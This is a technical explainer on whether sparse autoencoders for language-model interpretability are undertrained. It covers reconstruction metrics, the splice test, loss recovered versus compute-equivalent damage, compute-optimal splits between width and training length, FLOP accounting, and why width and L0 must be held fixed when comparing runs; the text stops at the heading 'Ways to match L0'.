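# Are sparse autoencoders undertrained? Training compute, reconstruction error and how to test for a limit

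## What a sparse autoencoder does, and how its damage to a model is measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, build SAEs because a language model's own neurons are hard to interpret, as a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. An SAE's directions tend to be easier to name. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports one direction for profanity and another for text inside quotation marks in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model.

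The rewriting loses information, so the language model predicts text worse when the rewritten activity replaces the original. Part of that damage may come from stopping the training run too early or running it badly, in which case the same SAE could have done better. The rest would come from limits that longer training doesn't remove, such as too few directions to choose from, too few directions allowed at once, or activity that is not a sparse sum of directions. Researchers have not settled how much of the damage comes from each cause, and the question is harder to answer because the common ways of measuring the damage give very different impressions of its size.

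### Activations, latents and L0

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token through its layers. In GPT-2 Small, this vector has 768 entries. Each layer uses the vector to compute an update and adds that update to it, so the vector accumulates the results of earlier layers. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. An activation is the value of such a vector at one layer and one token. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are usually applied to the residual stream, but they can also be applied to the output of a single component inside a layer.

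The superposition hypothesis motivates the design. It holds that a model represents far more concepts than its vectors have entries by giving each concept its own direction, and that the overlap between directions is tolerable because only a few concepts are present on any one token. An SAE is meant to recover those directions, so it has many more hidden units than the activation has entries and is restricted to using only a few of them at a time. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that the method does not depend on the hypothesis being fully right, because a faithful, sparse and readable decomposition would be useful even if some of the model's computation took another form.

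In the notation of Gao and colleagues, an SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The activation x has d entries and the hidden vector z has n. Each of the n hidden units is called a latent. A latent has a reading direction, which is one row of W_enc, and a writing direction, which is one column of W_dec. The encoder subtracts a learned centre, b_pre, from the activation, takes the dot product with each latent's reading direction and adds a bias to get that latent's pre-activation. The function σ then sets most of the pre-activations to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining nonzero value by that latent's writing direction, sums the products and adds b_pre back. The output, x̂, is the reconstruction.

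A sparse autoencoder's dictionary width n is its total number of latents, and its L0 is the number of latents active on a token (written k where the experimenter fixes it in advance). One of Gao and colleagues' autoencoders for GPT-2 Small has a width of 131,072 and k = 32, so it must describe each token's 768 activation values with 32 of its latents.

Training an SAE requires no labels. The experimenter runs the language model over a large body of text, collects its activations, and adjusts the SAE's weights to reduce the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² between each activation x and its reconstruction x̂. The language model's weights stay fixed. This basic objective does not include the model's predictions, so the damage to them has to be measured separately.

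### The activation rules

SAE designs differ mostly in the function σ and in what they add to the training loss. Suppose an SAE has six latents. On token A, their pre-activations are 5.0, 3.1, 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and −1.0. On token B, they are 1.2, 0.3, 0.1 and three negative numbers. For designs that use k, k is 2, and every JumpReLU threshold is 0.5.

| Rule | Kept on token A | Kept on token B | L0 |
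|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 5.0, 3.1, 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.2, 0.3, 0.1 | emerges from training |
| TopK | 5.0, 3.1 | 1.2, 0.3 | set exactly, for every token |
| BatchTopK | 5.0, 3.1, 0.9 | 1.2 | set as an average |
| JumpReLU | 5.0, 3.1, 0.9 | 1.2 | emerges from training |

ReLU, the oldest of these rules for language-model SAEs, only sets negative values to zero. Sparsity has to come from the training loss, which becomes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' values and λ is a weight that the experimenter picks. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active, but nobody knows how many until the run is done. The L1 penalty also has a side effect called shrinkage. Take a single latent whose correct value is 1, with λ = 1. The loss is (1 − z)² + z, which is lowest at z = 1/2, so training settles on half the right answer even though a perfect reconstruction was available.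 (The decoder's directions need a fixed length too, since otherwise the SAE could shrink every z, stretch the directions to match, and avoid the penalty without becoming any sparser.)

TopK removes the sparsity penalty. It keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token and discards the others, so the experimenter sets L0 directly and the main loss is plain squared error. Because k is the same for every token, token B keeps a second latent with a value of 0.3 while token A loses one with a value of 0.9.

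In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) relaxed the requirement that every token use exactly k latents. They ranked pre-activations across a whole batch of tokens and kept the largest, an average of k per token. In their trained SAEs, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a single threshold replaces the ranking, so a token's latents no longer depend on the rest of the batch. They estimated this threshold by averaging the smallest value kept in each of several batches.

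JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, setting pre-activations below it to zero and leaving those above it unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) train JumpReLU autoencoders with a penalty on the number of active latents, λ‖z‖₀. This avoids shrinkage because the penalty for an active latent is the same whatever its value. The count has no useful gradient with respect to the threshold, so they use an estimate of how the average loss would change if the threshold moved slightly. L0 again depends on λ, but this comes from the standard training loss rather than the activation function, and they also describe a variant that targets a chosen L0 by penalising (‖z‖₀/L0_target − 1)² instead.

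An experimenter who can't set L0 directly has to search for the penalty λ that produces it, and search again after changing the model, because the relation between λ and L0 isn't fixed. To get about 16, 32 and 64 active latents with JumpReLU, Bussmann and colleagues used penalties of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, and 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Google's Gemma 2 2B.

### Reconstruction error and explained variance

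The squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² means little by itself because activations in some models and layers are much larger than in others. The usual remedy is to divide by the error of the laziest possible reconstruction, one that answers with the average activation x̄ every time:

normalised error = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² / mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

The normalised error is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a reconstruction no better than the average. It is also called normalised MSE or fraction of variance unexplained. Explained variance (EV) is one minus the normalised error.

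In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained SAEs with about 32,000 latents on a middle layer of Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, using 640 million activations for each. At k = 32, TopK reached an EV of 0.681 and BatchTopK 0.680, so roughly a third of the variance was missing. JumpReLU reached 0.763, but its L0 had settled near 100, about three times as many active latents, so Koriagin and colleagues do not attribute the gain to the activation rule.

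Preprocessing also affects EV. Gao and colleagues centre every activation and scale it to length one before passing it to the SAE, which gives all tokens equal weight. Without that step, the tokens with the longest vectors dominate both the numerator and the denominator. They believe one of the main effects of normalising is to give less weight to the first positions in a text. EVs from different laboratories are therefore hard to compare unless the activations were preprocessed in the same way.

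### The splice test

Reconstruction error measures only how far the reconstruction x̂ is from the activation x. To measure how this error affects the language model, researchers run the model on a text up to the SAE's layer, replace x with x̂ at the tokens, and let the remaining layers run as usual. The resulting rise in the model's loss is the reconstruction damage.

The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. If the original model gave the right token a probability of 0.50 and the spliced model gives it 0.45, the loss on that token rises by ln(0.50/0.45), about 0.105 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The damage is measured as the difference between the two models' losses, because the original model's loss is already above zero. Gao and colleagues call this difference delta cross-entropy.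 *Jumping Ahead* calls it delta LM loss and uses it as the primary metric, ahead of the variance left unexplained.

A second measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the spliced model's predictions with the original's, regardless of which token actually comes next. It is the sum over all possible next tokens of p ln(p/q), where p is the original model's probability and q is the spliced model's. The two measures can disagree. Suppose the original model gives 0.5 to the right token and 0.3 and 0.2 to two wrong ones, and splicing swaps the last two probabilities. Cross-entropy stays the same, but the KL divergence is about 0.04 nats because the predictions changed. Splicing can also improve cross-entropy on a particular token by chance, while the KL divergence is never negative.

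An activation x can be written as x̂ + e, where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction and e is the part it failed to reconstruct. All the damage in a splice test comes from deleting e, since adding it back would make the model run exactly as before. The damage can depend on e's direction as well as its length, because later layers may respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. Two SAEs with the same reconstruction error can therefore do different amounts of damage.

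Bussmann and colleagues ran into this on Gemma 2 2B. Their BatchTopK SAEs had a lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU SAEs at every sparsity they tried, k = 16, 32 and 64. Only at k = 16 did they also do less damage. Anyone who ranked the two designs by EV would have picked a different winner, in most of these settings, from someone who ran the splice test. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, cite the same comparison and recommend treating reconstruction and the preservation of behaviour as separate endpoints. They also ask that comparisons match average sparsity, data and the protocol for inserting the reconstruction. (Even the splice test is a proxy. It tests whether the latents carry enough information for the model to work with, and a person may still be unable to read them.)

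### Fraction of loss recovered

A rise of 0.1 nats is hard to judge. Is it a rounding error or a catastrophe? The most common answer sets the damage against that of zero ablation, which replaces the activation with a vector of zeros:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_original) / (L_zero − L_original)

A perfect SAE scores 100%, and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use this form in the Gated SAE paper. *SAEBench*, a benchmark suite for SAEs (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), uses the equivalent formula (L_SAE − L_zero) / (L_original − L_zero).

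The weakness of this score is its denominator, which includes the model's loss when the residual stream is zeroed. Zeroing deletes everything the earlier layers computed about the text, so the model predicts very badly and almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues made this objection in 2024, writing that with so high a baseline loss, even a very poor explanation of the model's behaviour can get a high score.

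The denominator also varies across the network. Zeroing one component's output leaves the rest of the residual stream intact, so it can raise the loss far less than zeroing the whole stream. If an SAE raises the loss by 0.13 nats at a site where zero ablation raises it by 7.2 nats, it has recovered 98.2% of the loss. At a site where zero ablation raises the loss by 0.5 nats, the same damage gives a score of 74%. Loss recovered can rank SAEs at one site of one model, but a comparison between sites mixes the quality of the SAE with the importance of the site.

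### Pretraining compute of an equally good model

Gao and colleagues proposed measuring the damage in terms of pretraining compute instead. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and its loss falls fairly regularly as compute increases. One can therefore work out how much pretraining compute would produce a model with the same loss as the spliced model, and express that amount as a share of the compute used to pretrain the original model.

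Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues applied both measures to their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens, taken from a layer five sixths of the way through the network. They said they lacked the compute to train it to convergence. Measured against zero ablation, the autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss, a figure given in a footnote for completeness. With the autoencoder spliced in, GPT-4 had the same loss as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. OpenAI's public summary, *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, describes this limitation as "roughly 10x less compute". The peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), kept both figures.

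The two numbers sound as if they described different autoencoders. A toy loss curve shows how they fit together. The values are hypothetical and have nothing to do with GPT-4's real losses. Let a model's loss be

L(C) = 1.5 + 0.5 × C^(−0.1)

where C is pretraining compute as a fraction of the full run. The finished model has C = 1 and a loss of 2.0 nats. Let zero ablation push the loss to 9.2 nats. That is bad but not absurd: a blind guess spread evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would cost 10.8.

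| Spliced model is as good as a model trained with | Loss (nats) | Damage (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the compute | 2.000 | 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 2.129 | 0.129 | 98.2% |
| 1% | 2.292 | 0.292 | 95.9% |
| 0.1% | 2.498 | 0.498 | 93.1% |
| (zero ablation) | 9.200 | 7.200 | 0% |

An SAE that destroyed 99.9% of the value of pretraining, measured in compute, would still score 93% against zero ablation in this example. Most of the fall in loss from 9.2 nats happens early in pretraining, as the model learns which tokens are common and which tend to follow one another, and the last few tenths of a nat take nearly all the compute. The zero-ablation score compares the SAE's damage with the whole fall in loss, while the compute equivalent compares it with the slow part at the end, where mediocre and strong models differ.

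This compression makes it harder to see whether a change in training helped. Halving the damage in the second row, from 0.129 to 0.065 nats, raises loss recovered only from 98.2% to 99.1%, which a reader could easily take for noise. The same change raises the compute equivalent from 10% to about 30%.

The compute scale has its own defects. It requires a loss curve, which means training a series of smaller models with the same architecture and training setup. OpenAI had such a series for GPT-4, but most groups that train SAEs on somebody else's model don't have one. The result also depends heavily on how steep the curve is. If the exponent in the toy example changes from −0.1 to −0.05, the same 0.129 nats of damage corresponds to 1% of the compute instead of 10%. A spliced GPT-4 and a smaller model with the same loss may also have different abilities, since they may go wrong on different tokens.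 The raw rise in cross-entropy, in nats, avoids these problems and is the safest measure for comparing two SAEs for the same model and site. The scaled versions are useful for judging whether the remaining damage is large.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 64,000 latents on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Loss recovered rose from 0.984 with a data budget of 5 million activations to 0.989 with 500 million. The shortfall therefore fell from 1.6% of the zero-ablation gap to 1.1%, a reduction of roughly a third, though a small part of this may be due to a rise in L0 from 85.6 to 87.2. How much that reduction matters depends on where Qwen3-8B sits on its own loss curve. The GPT-4 autoencoder, whose damage was equivalent to losing nine tenths of the pretraining compute, had not converged when its training ended. Longer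 training might have reduced that damage with the same 16 million latents and the same L0, but it is unclear by how much.

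## What "undertrained" can mean, and how training compute is counted

An SAE is undertrained in the most literal sense when its developers stop training before the error has levelled off, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4 autoencoder. "Undertrained" can also mean that the compute was used on an SAE of the wrong size, that the training data had too little variety, or that the run settled on a poor solution. An SAE can have any one of these four faults without the others, and continuing the run fixes only the first.

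### Four faults under one name

An SAE was stopped early if more training, at the same width and L0 and on the same kind of data, would have lowered its error. The error usually falls slowly for a long time, so the experimenter has to choose a tolerance, as well as which metric to watch. The choice of metric matters in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024), which compares SAEs trained for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 times a base number of steps and checks how closely an approximation built from two eigenvectors tracks each latent's activity. In the short runs the correlations fell into two clusters, and the paper calls those SAEs "under-trained". With longer training the correlations rose and the clusters vanished. Other metrics changed only marginally, so someone watching only those would have judged the short runs finished.

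Compute is badly split if a different combination of width and training length would have reached a lower error for the same number of FLOPs (floating-point operations, single additions or multiplications). A wider SAE takes more compute per token, so a fixed amount of compute can train either many latents briefly or fewer latents for longer. Fixing a bad split requires training a different SAE.

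An SAE is short of data if it saw too few unique activations, however many times it saw them. Koriagin and colleagues give the simplest argument for why this matters. If a concept occurs on a fraction p of tokens, and the training set is U independent activations, the set misses the concept altogether with probability (1 − p)^U. For a concept that turns up once in ten million tokens and a set of five million activations, that is about 61%. Further passes over the set can't teach the SAE a direction that never appears in it. (Activations from the same text are correlated, so they treat this as a motivation for their experiments and not as a guarantee.)

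Finally, the optimiser may have settled on a poor solution. In that case the error has stopped falling, even though the same data could have produced a better SAE at the same width and L0. Dead latents are the most visible symptom. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic production model, and about 65% of the latents were dead at the end of training. The remedy is to change the training recipe, for example the learning rate or initialisation.

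### Limits that better training cannot remove

Let E*(n, k) be the lowest error that any SAE of a given design could reach with n latents and an L0 of k. The error of an actual run then has two parts:

error = E*(n, k) + training gap

Stopping early, training on too little data and optimising badly all add to the training gap. E*(n, k) reflects the limits set by width, L0 and the shape of the activations. Splitting compute badly between width and training length can increase either one, because an SAE that is too narrow has a high E* and one that is too wide for its training length has a large gap.

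Nobody can compute E* for a real model, because finding the best possible SAE is a training problem. But E* never rises with width, because a wide SAE can reproduce a narrow one if its extra latents stay off. So if a wider SAE reconstructs worse than a narrower one at the same L0, the cause must be in the training.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) may have found such a case in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained JumpReLU SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents throughout Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. At the attention output of layer 2, the larger SAE explained unusually little variance at target L0s of both 80 and 160. They tentatively suggest that the extra latents mostly increased feature splitting (one concept split across several latents) and made optimisation harder. Feature splitting can't raise E*, so if the smaller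 SAE did better at the same realised L0, the larger one was badly optimised or its training stopped too early. We can't tell which from this comparison, because a wider SAE also needs more tokens to converge.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* separates data from optimisation in a similar way. Its main theorem gives conditions under which an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data ends up with the same latents as one trained on all of it, as the amount of data grows. The conditions include that error on the sample approaches error on the full distribution, that the optimiser approaches the best solution for its sample, and that the best solution is unique up to the order of the latents. The uniqueness condition has no counterpart in reconstruction error, because two SAEs could both have an error of exactly E* and still contain different latents.

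### Telling the faults apart

Koriagin and colleagues trained SAEs of four widths on a middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B, all with k = 32 and budgets of 128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion activations. The FLOPs for training an SAE grow with width times tokens, so halving the width and doubling the tokens leaves the compute unchanged. Comparing their runs can therefore distinguish several of the faults. The EVs in the table are theirs.

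| Faults to separate | Test case | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped early, badly split | 128,000 latents and 640M tokens give an EV of 0.711. Twice the tokens give 0.720. Half the width with twice the tokens gives 0.703. | Stopped early. The split beats the narrower alternative. |
| Stopped early, short of data | 16,000 latents trained for 128M tokens reach 0.580 with 1M unique activations and 0.639 with 128M. | Short of data. Both runs had the same length. |
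| Badly split, short of data | 16,000 latents and 1.28B tokens give 0.653, and 20M unique activations do almost as well. Twice the width with half the tokens gives 0.680. | Badly split. |
| Badly split, badly optimised | Templeton and colleagues chose the length of their 34-million-latent run from a compute-optimal law, and 65% of the latents died. | Badly optimised. |
| Stopped early, badly optimised | A hypothetical run has had a flat error for a billion tokens while half its latents are dead. | Badly optimised. |
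| Short of data, badly optimised | Two hypothetical runs see the same plentiful activations at different learning rates. Both go flat, one at a higher error. | The worse run is badly optimised. |

The grid consists of single runs without error bars, so a gap of 0.008 in EV deserves some caution, but the wider, shorter run has the higher EV at all three pairs of widths. This advantage must end at some width, because an SAE with a vast number of latents and hardly any training would be useless. There is a hint of this at the smallest compute budget, where 128,000 latents with 128 million tokens reached 0.673, below the 0.680 of 32,000 latents with 640 million tokens. The second run used a quarter more compute, which may account for some of the difference.

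For the 34-million-latent SAE, Anthropic used a compute-optimal law fitted to runs with its own training recipe, so the law gives the best split of compute for that recipe. A recipe that kept more latents alive could have a different best split.

### Error for a given compute, and error at convergence

Gao and colleagues distinguish two ways of choosing how long to train. In the first, L(C), the experimenter looks for the lowest error achievable with C FLOPs, whether or not the SAE has converged. Language-model developers usually choose a model's size and training length this way. In the second, L(N), the experimenter trains an SAE of fixed width until its error stops improving by more than some tolerance.

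An SAE on the L(C) curve has nearly always stopped training before it converged. At the best split of compute between width and training length, widening the SAE by 1% and training it 1% longer must lower the error by equal amounts. Both use the same extra compute, so if one helped more, shifting compute towards it would lower the error without increasing the total. As long as extra latents still help, training the same latents for longer helps too. An SAE that its makers describe as compute-optimal is therefore one they expect to improve with more training.

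Gao and colleagues call L(C) "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs. Language model developers want predictions and don't care how many parameters produced them, but an SAE's users want the latents themselves, and a lower error is easier to reach with more latents. L(N) avoids this problem but takes more compute, and in practice Gao and colleagues would train to some point between the two. They also found that batch size and gradient clipping (a cap on the size of each update) affected L(C) substantially and L(N) much less, so an L(C) curve partly measures how fast an SAE learns under a given training setup.

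Training to convergence only rules out that training stopped too early. Gao and colleagues describe L(N) as a bound on the best reconstruction that their training method can achieve. Another method might do better at the same width, so L(N) is an upper estimate of E*. Gao and colleagues thought the optimisation could "likely be greatly improved".

### Tokens to convergence

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the number of tokens an SAE needed to converge grew roughly as n^0.6 for GPT-2 Small and n^0.65 for GPT-4, where n is the number of latents. Ten times as many latents needed about 4.0 times as many tokens on GPT-2 Small and 4.5 times as many on GPT-4. Each token also takes ten times as much compute to process, so the FLOPs to convergence rose by factors of about 40 and 45. Gao and colleagues warn that the individual fits are noisy, especially for GPT-4, because they tried only a coarse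 set of learning rates and the token count depends on the learning rate.

They also argue that the trend can't continue forever. Only k latents are active on a token, and the reconstruction loss sends a learning signal only to those. Over T tokens, an average latent is therefore active kT/n times. If T grows as n^0.65, this average shrinks as n^(−0.35). Ten times the width leaves each latent with 45% as many examples, and a thousand times the width leaves it with 9%. Far enough along the trend, each latent would learn its direction from almost nothing. At some width, then, the number of tokens has to start growing about as fast as the number of latents. (They note a slight complication. With their initialisation, an infinitely wide TopK SAE would be optimal before any training, so the exponent could stay very slightly below 1. The effect sets in too slowly to matter at realistic widths.)

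The GPT-4 autoencoder was trained on 40 billion tokens, or about 2,400 for each of its 16 million latents. Its loss never reached L(N), so Gao and colleagues left it out of their series of converged SAEs.

A crude extrapolation can estimate how many tokens the 16-million-latent autoencoder needed to converge. In a sweep over learning rates and six widths, from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, their runs converged after 0.6 to 7.9 billion tokens. If 65,536 latents need between 2 and 8 billion tokens, then 16 million latents, which is 256 times as many, need about 256^0.65, or 37, times as many tokens. That gives 75 to 300 billion, roughly two to seven times what the autoencoder received. The true figure could be higher if the exponent has already begun to rise at that width. This estimate doesn't show how much the missing tokens would have reduced the error, because error by definition falls most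 slowly just before convergence.

### What tenfold compute buys

For SAEs trained on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted this curve to the compute-optimal runs:

L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

L is the normalised error and C is compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining FLOPs. In these runs, C ranged from about a billionth to a hundred-thousandth, and the smallest SAEs were off the trend. The constant 0.09 is the curve's floor, the error that would remain under this fit however much compute one added.

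The curve gives an error of 0.269 at a millionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute and 0.237 at a hundred-thousandth, so this tenfold increase lowers the error by 12%. The part of the error above the floor falls by about 18% with every tenfold increase, since 10^(−0.084) is about 0.82. Halving that part takes about 3,800 times the compute. If the curve held to C = 1, an SAE trained with as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining would still have an error of 0.146.

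A tenfold increase in compute along this curve goes partly into more latents and partly into longer training, so it doesn't measure the effect of longer training alone, but the curve does limit how large that effect can be. Suppose an SAE that lies on the curve at a millionth of GPT-4's compute is trained on ten times as many tokens with the same number of latents. The longer run uses a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve shows that the lowest error any run with that much compute can reach using Gao and colleagues' recipe is 0.237. Longer training could therefore remove at most 12% of this SAE's reconstruction error, which is a modest improvement. An SAE whose compute is badly split between latents and training length starts above the curve and may have more to gain, and a better recipe could lower the whole curve.

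### How to split a growing budget

Anthropic's interpretability team studied the split between width and training steps before Gao and colleagues did. *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a sweep over both for SAEs on a four-layer transformer, and the team asks readers to treat such results like a colleague's preliminary findings at a lab meeting. Templeton and colleagues then repeated the analysis on Claude 3 Sonnet. As compute increased, the lowest loss fell approximately as a power law, and the best width and the best number of steps both grew as power laws. The best width grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps, but they caution that this may change at larger budgets.

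Suppose "somewhat faster" means that the best width grows as C^0.55 and the best number of steps as C^0.45. (These exponents are made up.) Ten times the compute would then buy 3.5 times the latents and 2.8 times the steps. Training length would grow as width to the power 0.82, which is faster than the 0.65 that Gao and colleagues found for tokens to convergence on GPT-4, so larger compute-optimal SAEs would end up closer to convergence than smaller ones. If the width exponent were above about 0.61, larger SAEs would instead stop further from convergence. The two laboratories used different models and different kinds of SAE, so we can't tell from their results which of these holds.

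Anthropic's law also optimises a different quantity. Its SAEs use ReLU with an L1 penalty, and the loss in the sweep is the squared error plus five times that penalty, so L0, the number of latents active on a token, can change substantially while the loss barely changes. Anthropic mentions cases where training half as many latents for twice as long, with the same compute, changed the error and the penalty by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%.

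### Counting the FLOPs

Koriagin and colleagues' SAE with 65,536 latents and a budget of 1.28 billion activations makes a convenient worked example. Each Llama-3.1 8B activation has 4,096 entries. The encoder and the decoder each contain 4,096 × 65,536 weights, about 268 million, for a total of 537 million. (The biases add less than 0.1 million.) The usual rule of thumb for training is 6 FLOPs per weight per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass:

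6 × 537 million × 1.28 billion ≈ 4.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs

Generating the activations requires only a forward pass through the language model, which takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter per token. For 8 billion parameters and 1.28 billion tokens, that comes to 2.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, five times the compute used to train the SAE. The experimenter can stop the forward pass at the layer the SAE reads, which saves about half of this compute for a middle layer.

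Sparse kernels reduce the SAE's side of the bill. A kernel is a low-level routine that carries out an operation on a graphics processor. Training an SAE takes six large matrix multiplications, and with ordinary kernels each costs about the same:

- the encoder's forward pass
- the decoder's forward pass
- the gradient for the decoder's weights
- the gradient for the latents
- the gradient for the encoder's weights
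- the gradient for the centre b_pre

With k = 32, all but 32 of the 65,536 latents are zero on any token. Gao and colleagues wrote kernels that skip the zeros, so the two decoder operations, the gradients for the latents and the gradients for the encoder's weights take almost no compute. For b_pre, they sum the gradients over the batch before multiplying by the encoder's weights, so the multiplication happens once per batch instead of once per token. The encoder's forward pass still takes as much compute as before, since the SAE has to compute every pre-activation to find the 32 largest. Only this one of the six operations still takes substantial compute, so the theoretical saving approaches a factor of six. In the example, the SAE's compute drops from 4.1 × 10¹⁸ to 0.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

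The table gives the costs in units of 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

| Set-up | Generating activations | Training the SAE | Total | SAE's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full forward pass, ordinary kernels | 20.5 | 4.1 | 24.6 | 17% |
| Half the forward pass, ordinary kernels | 10.2 | 4.1 | 14.4 | 29% |
| Half the forward pass, sparse kernels | 10.2 | 0.7 | 10.9 | 6% |
| The same, with 80 million activations used 16 times each | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 52% |

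The last row uses the smallest set of unique activations that came within 0.005 EV of the best result at this width and budget. Reuse cuts the number of stored activations 16-fold and total FLOPs about 8-fold. With ordinary kernels, FLOPs would fall only 3-fold, because reuse does not reduce the compute spent training the SAE itself. These counts are idealised, and Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running time.

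How compute is counted also affects which split between width and training length is best. Anthropic takes compute to be proportional to width times steps, which leaves out the language model's forward passes and means that doubling the width adds as much compute as doubling the training length. In the table's second row, doubling the width raises the total by 29%, or by only 6% with sparse kernels, while doubling the number of fresh tokens doubles it. When fresh activations are generated for a single SAE, the best split is therefore a wider SAE trained on fewer tokens than Anthropic's rule implies, and that SAE will stop further from convergence. If many SAEs share one stored set of activations, generating it adds little to each SAE's share of the compute, and Anthropic's rule is about right.

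## Why width and sparsity must be held fixed in a comparison

To measure the effect of extra training, an experimenter has to compare SAEs that differ only in their training. A wider dictionary or a higher L0 also lowers reconstruction error, even when both SAEs have converged. If either changes between two runs, the experimenter can't tell how much of the improvement came from training.

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula that shows how large these effects are. It gives the normalised error of converged TopK autoencoders on GPT-4, with n latents of which k are active:

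L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Putting in a few values gives the following.

| Latents (n) | Active (k) | Predicted error | Change from first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 32 | 0.474 | |
| 65,536 | 32 | 0.445 | −6% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 0.431 | −9% |
| 32,768 | 40 | 0.460 | −3% |

The last row is the most worrying, because a rise in L0 from 32 to 40 is easy to overlook. It lowers the error by about as much as Koriagin and colleagues gained by doubling the training of their 128,000-latent SAE. (The two results come from different language models, so the comparison is rough.)

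Width helps because a wider SAE has more possible sets of active latents. An SAE with 32,768 latents and k = 32 has about 2^362 such sets. Doubling the width raises this to about 2^394, which adds one bit of information for each active latent. Gao and colleagues call this a looser information bottleneck.

### Perfect reconstruction with one active latent

Gao and colleagues give the limiting case of an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1, the sparsest setting. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for every possible direction, but it would explain nothing.

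Adding latents can reduce reconstruction error whether or not the activations contain any concepts. Suppose the activations have two entries and length 1, and are spread evenly around a circle. With k = 1 and eight evenly spaced latents, the nearest latent is never more than 22.5° away, and the mean squared error is 5%. With eighty latents, the error falls to 0.05% because the latents form a finer grid over the circle. Covering 768 dimensions this finely would take an impractical number of latents, but a real SAE can still get part of its gain from extra width in this way.

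Raising k leads to a different trivial solution, because almost any dictionary can reconstruct the activation easily as k approaches its number of entries. Gao and colleagues say their formula holds only for small k. On GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 entries, SAEs with k = 512 had latents that were active on a large share of tokens. These SAEs also did worse on two measures of latent quality that had improved as k rose from low values.

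### How L0 drifts under a penalty

TopK keeps L0 fixed throughout training. With an L1 penalty or JumpReLU, the experimenter sets the strength of the sparsity penalty, and L0 depends on what the SAE has learned so far. Suppose a JumpReLU SAE's loss includes a penalty of 0.4 for each active latent, and a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the activation. Early in training, the nearest latent points 53° away from the concept's vector. Switching it on would remove 0.36 of squared error, which is less than the penalty, so the loss is lower with the latent off. After more training, the angle has shrunk to 18° and the latent would remove 0.90, so it switches on and L0 rises.

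L0 can also fall with further training. Suppose two latents are at right angles to each other and each lies 45° from the concept, in the same plane. Each removes 0.5 of squared error, which outweighs the sparsity penalty for activating it, so both are active. Once further training turns one of them to point along the concept, that latent reconstructs the concept alone and the other stops activating.

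The penalty also usually changes during a run, because experimenters raise it gradually at the start. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, raised theirs over only the first 100 million tokens so that it would stay constant for most of training. If the penalty instead rises over a fixed share of each run, a short run and a long run have different penalties at the same token count.

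A longer run that ends with a lower error and a higher L0 may therefore have only moved along the sparsity-error tradeoff curve. The shorter run might have reached the same point with a smaller sparsity penalty. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) describes this kind of movement when fine-tuning a trained SAE whose activation function has been replaced with a trainable ratio of polynomials. When the fine-tuning used an L1 penalty, the results stayed on the original SAE's curve whatever the size of the penalty.

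Drift in L0 can also hide an improvement. If L0 falls during the extra training and the error stays the same, the SAE has improved, but a plot of error against tokens is flat.

### Ways to match L0

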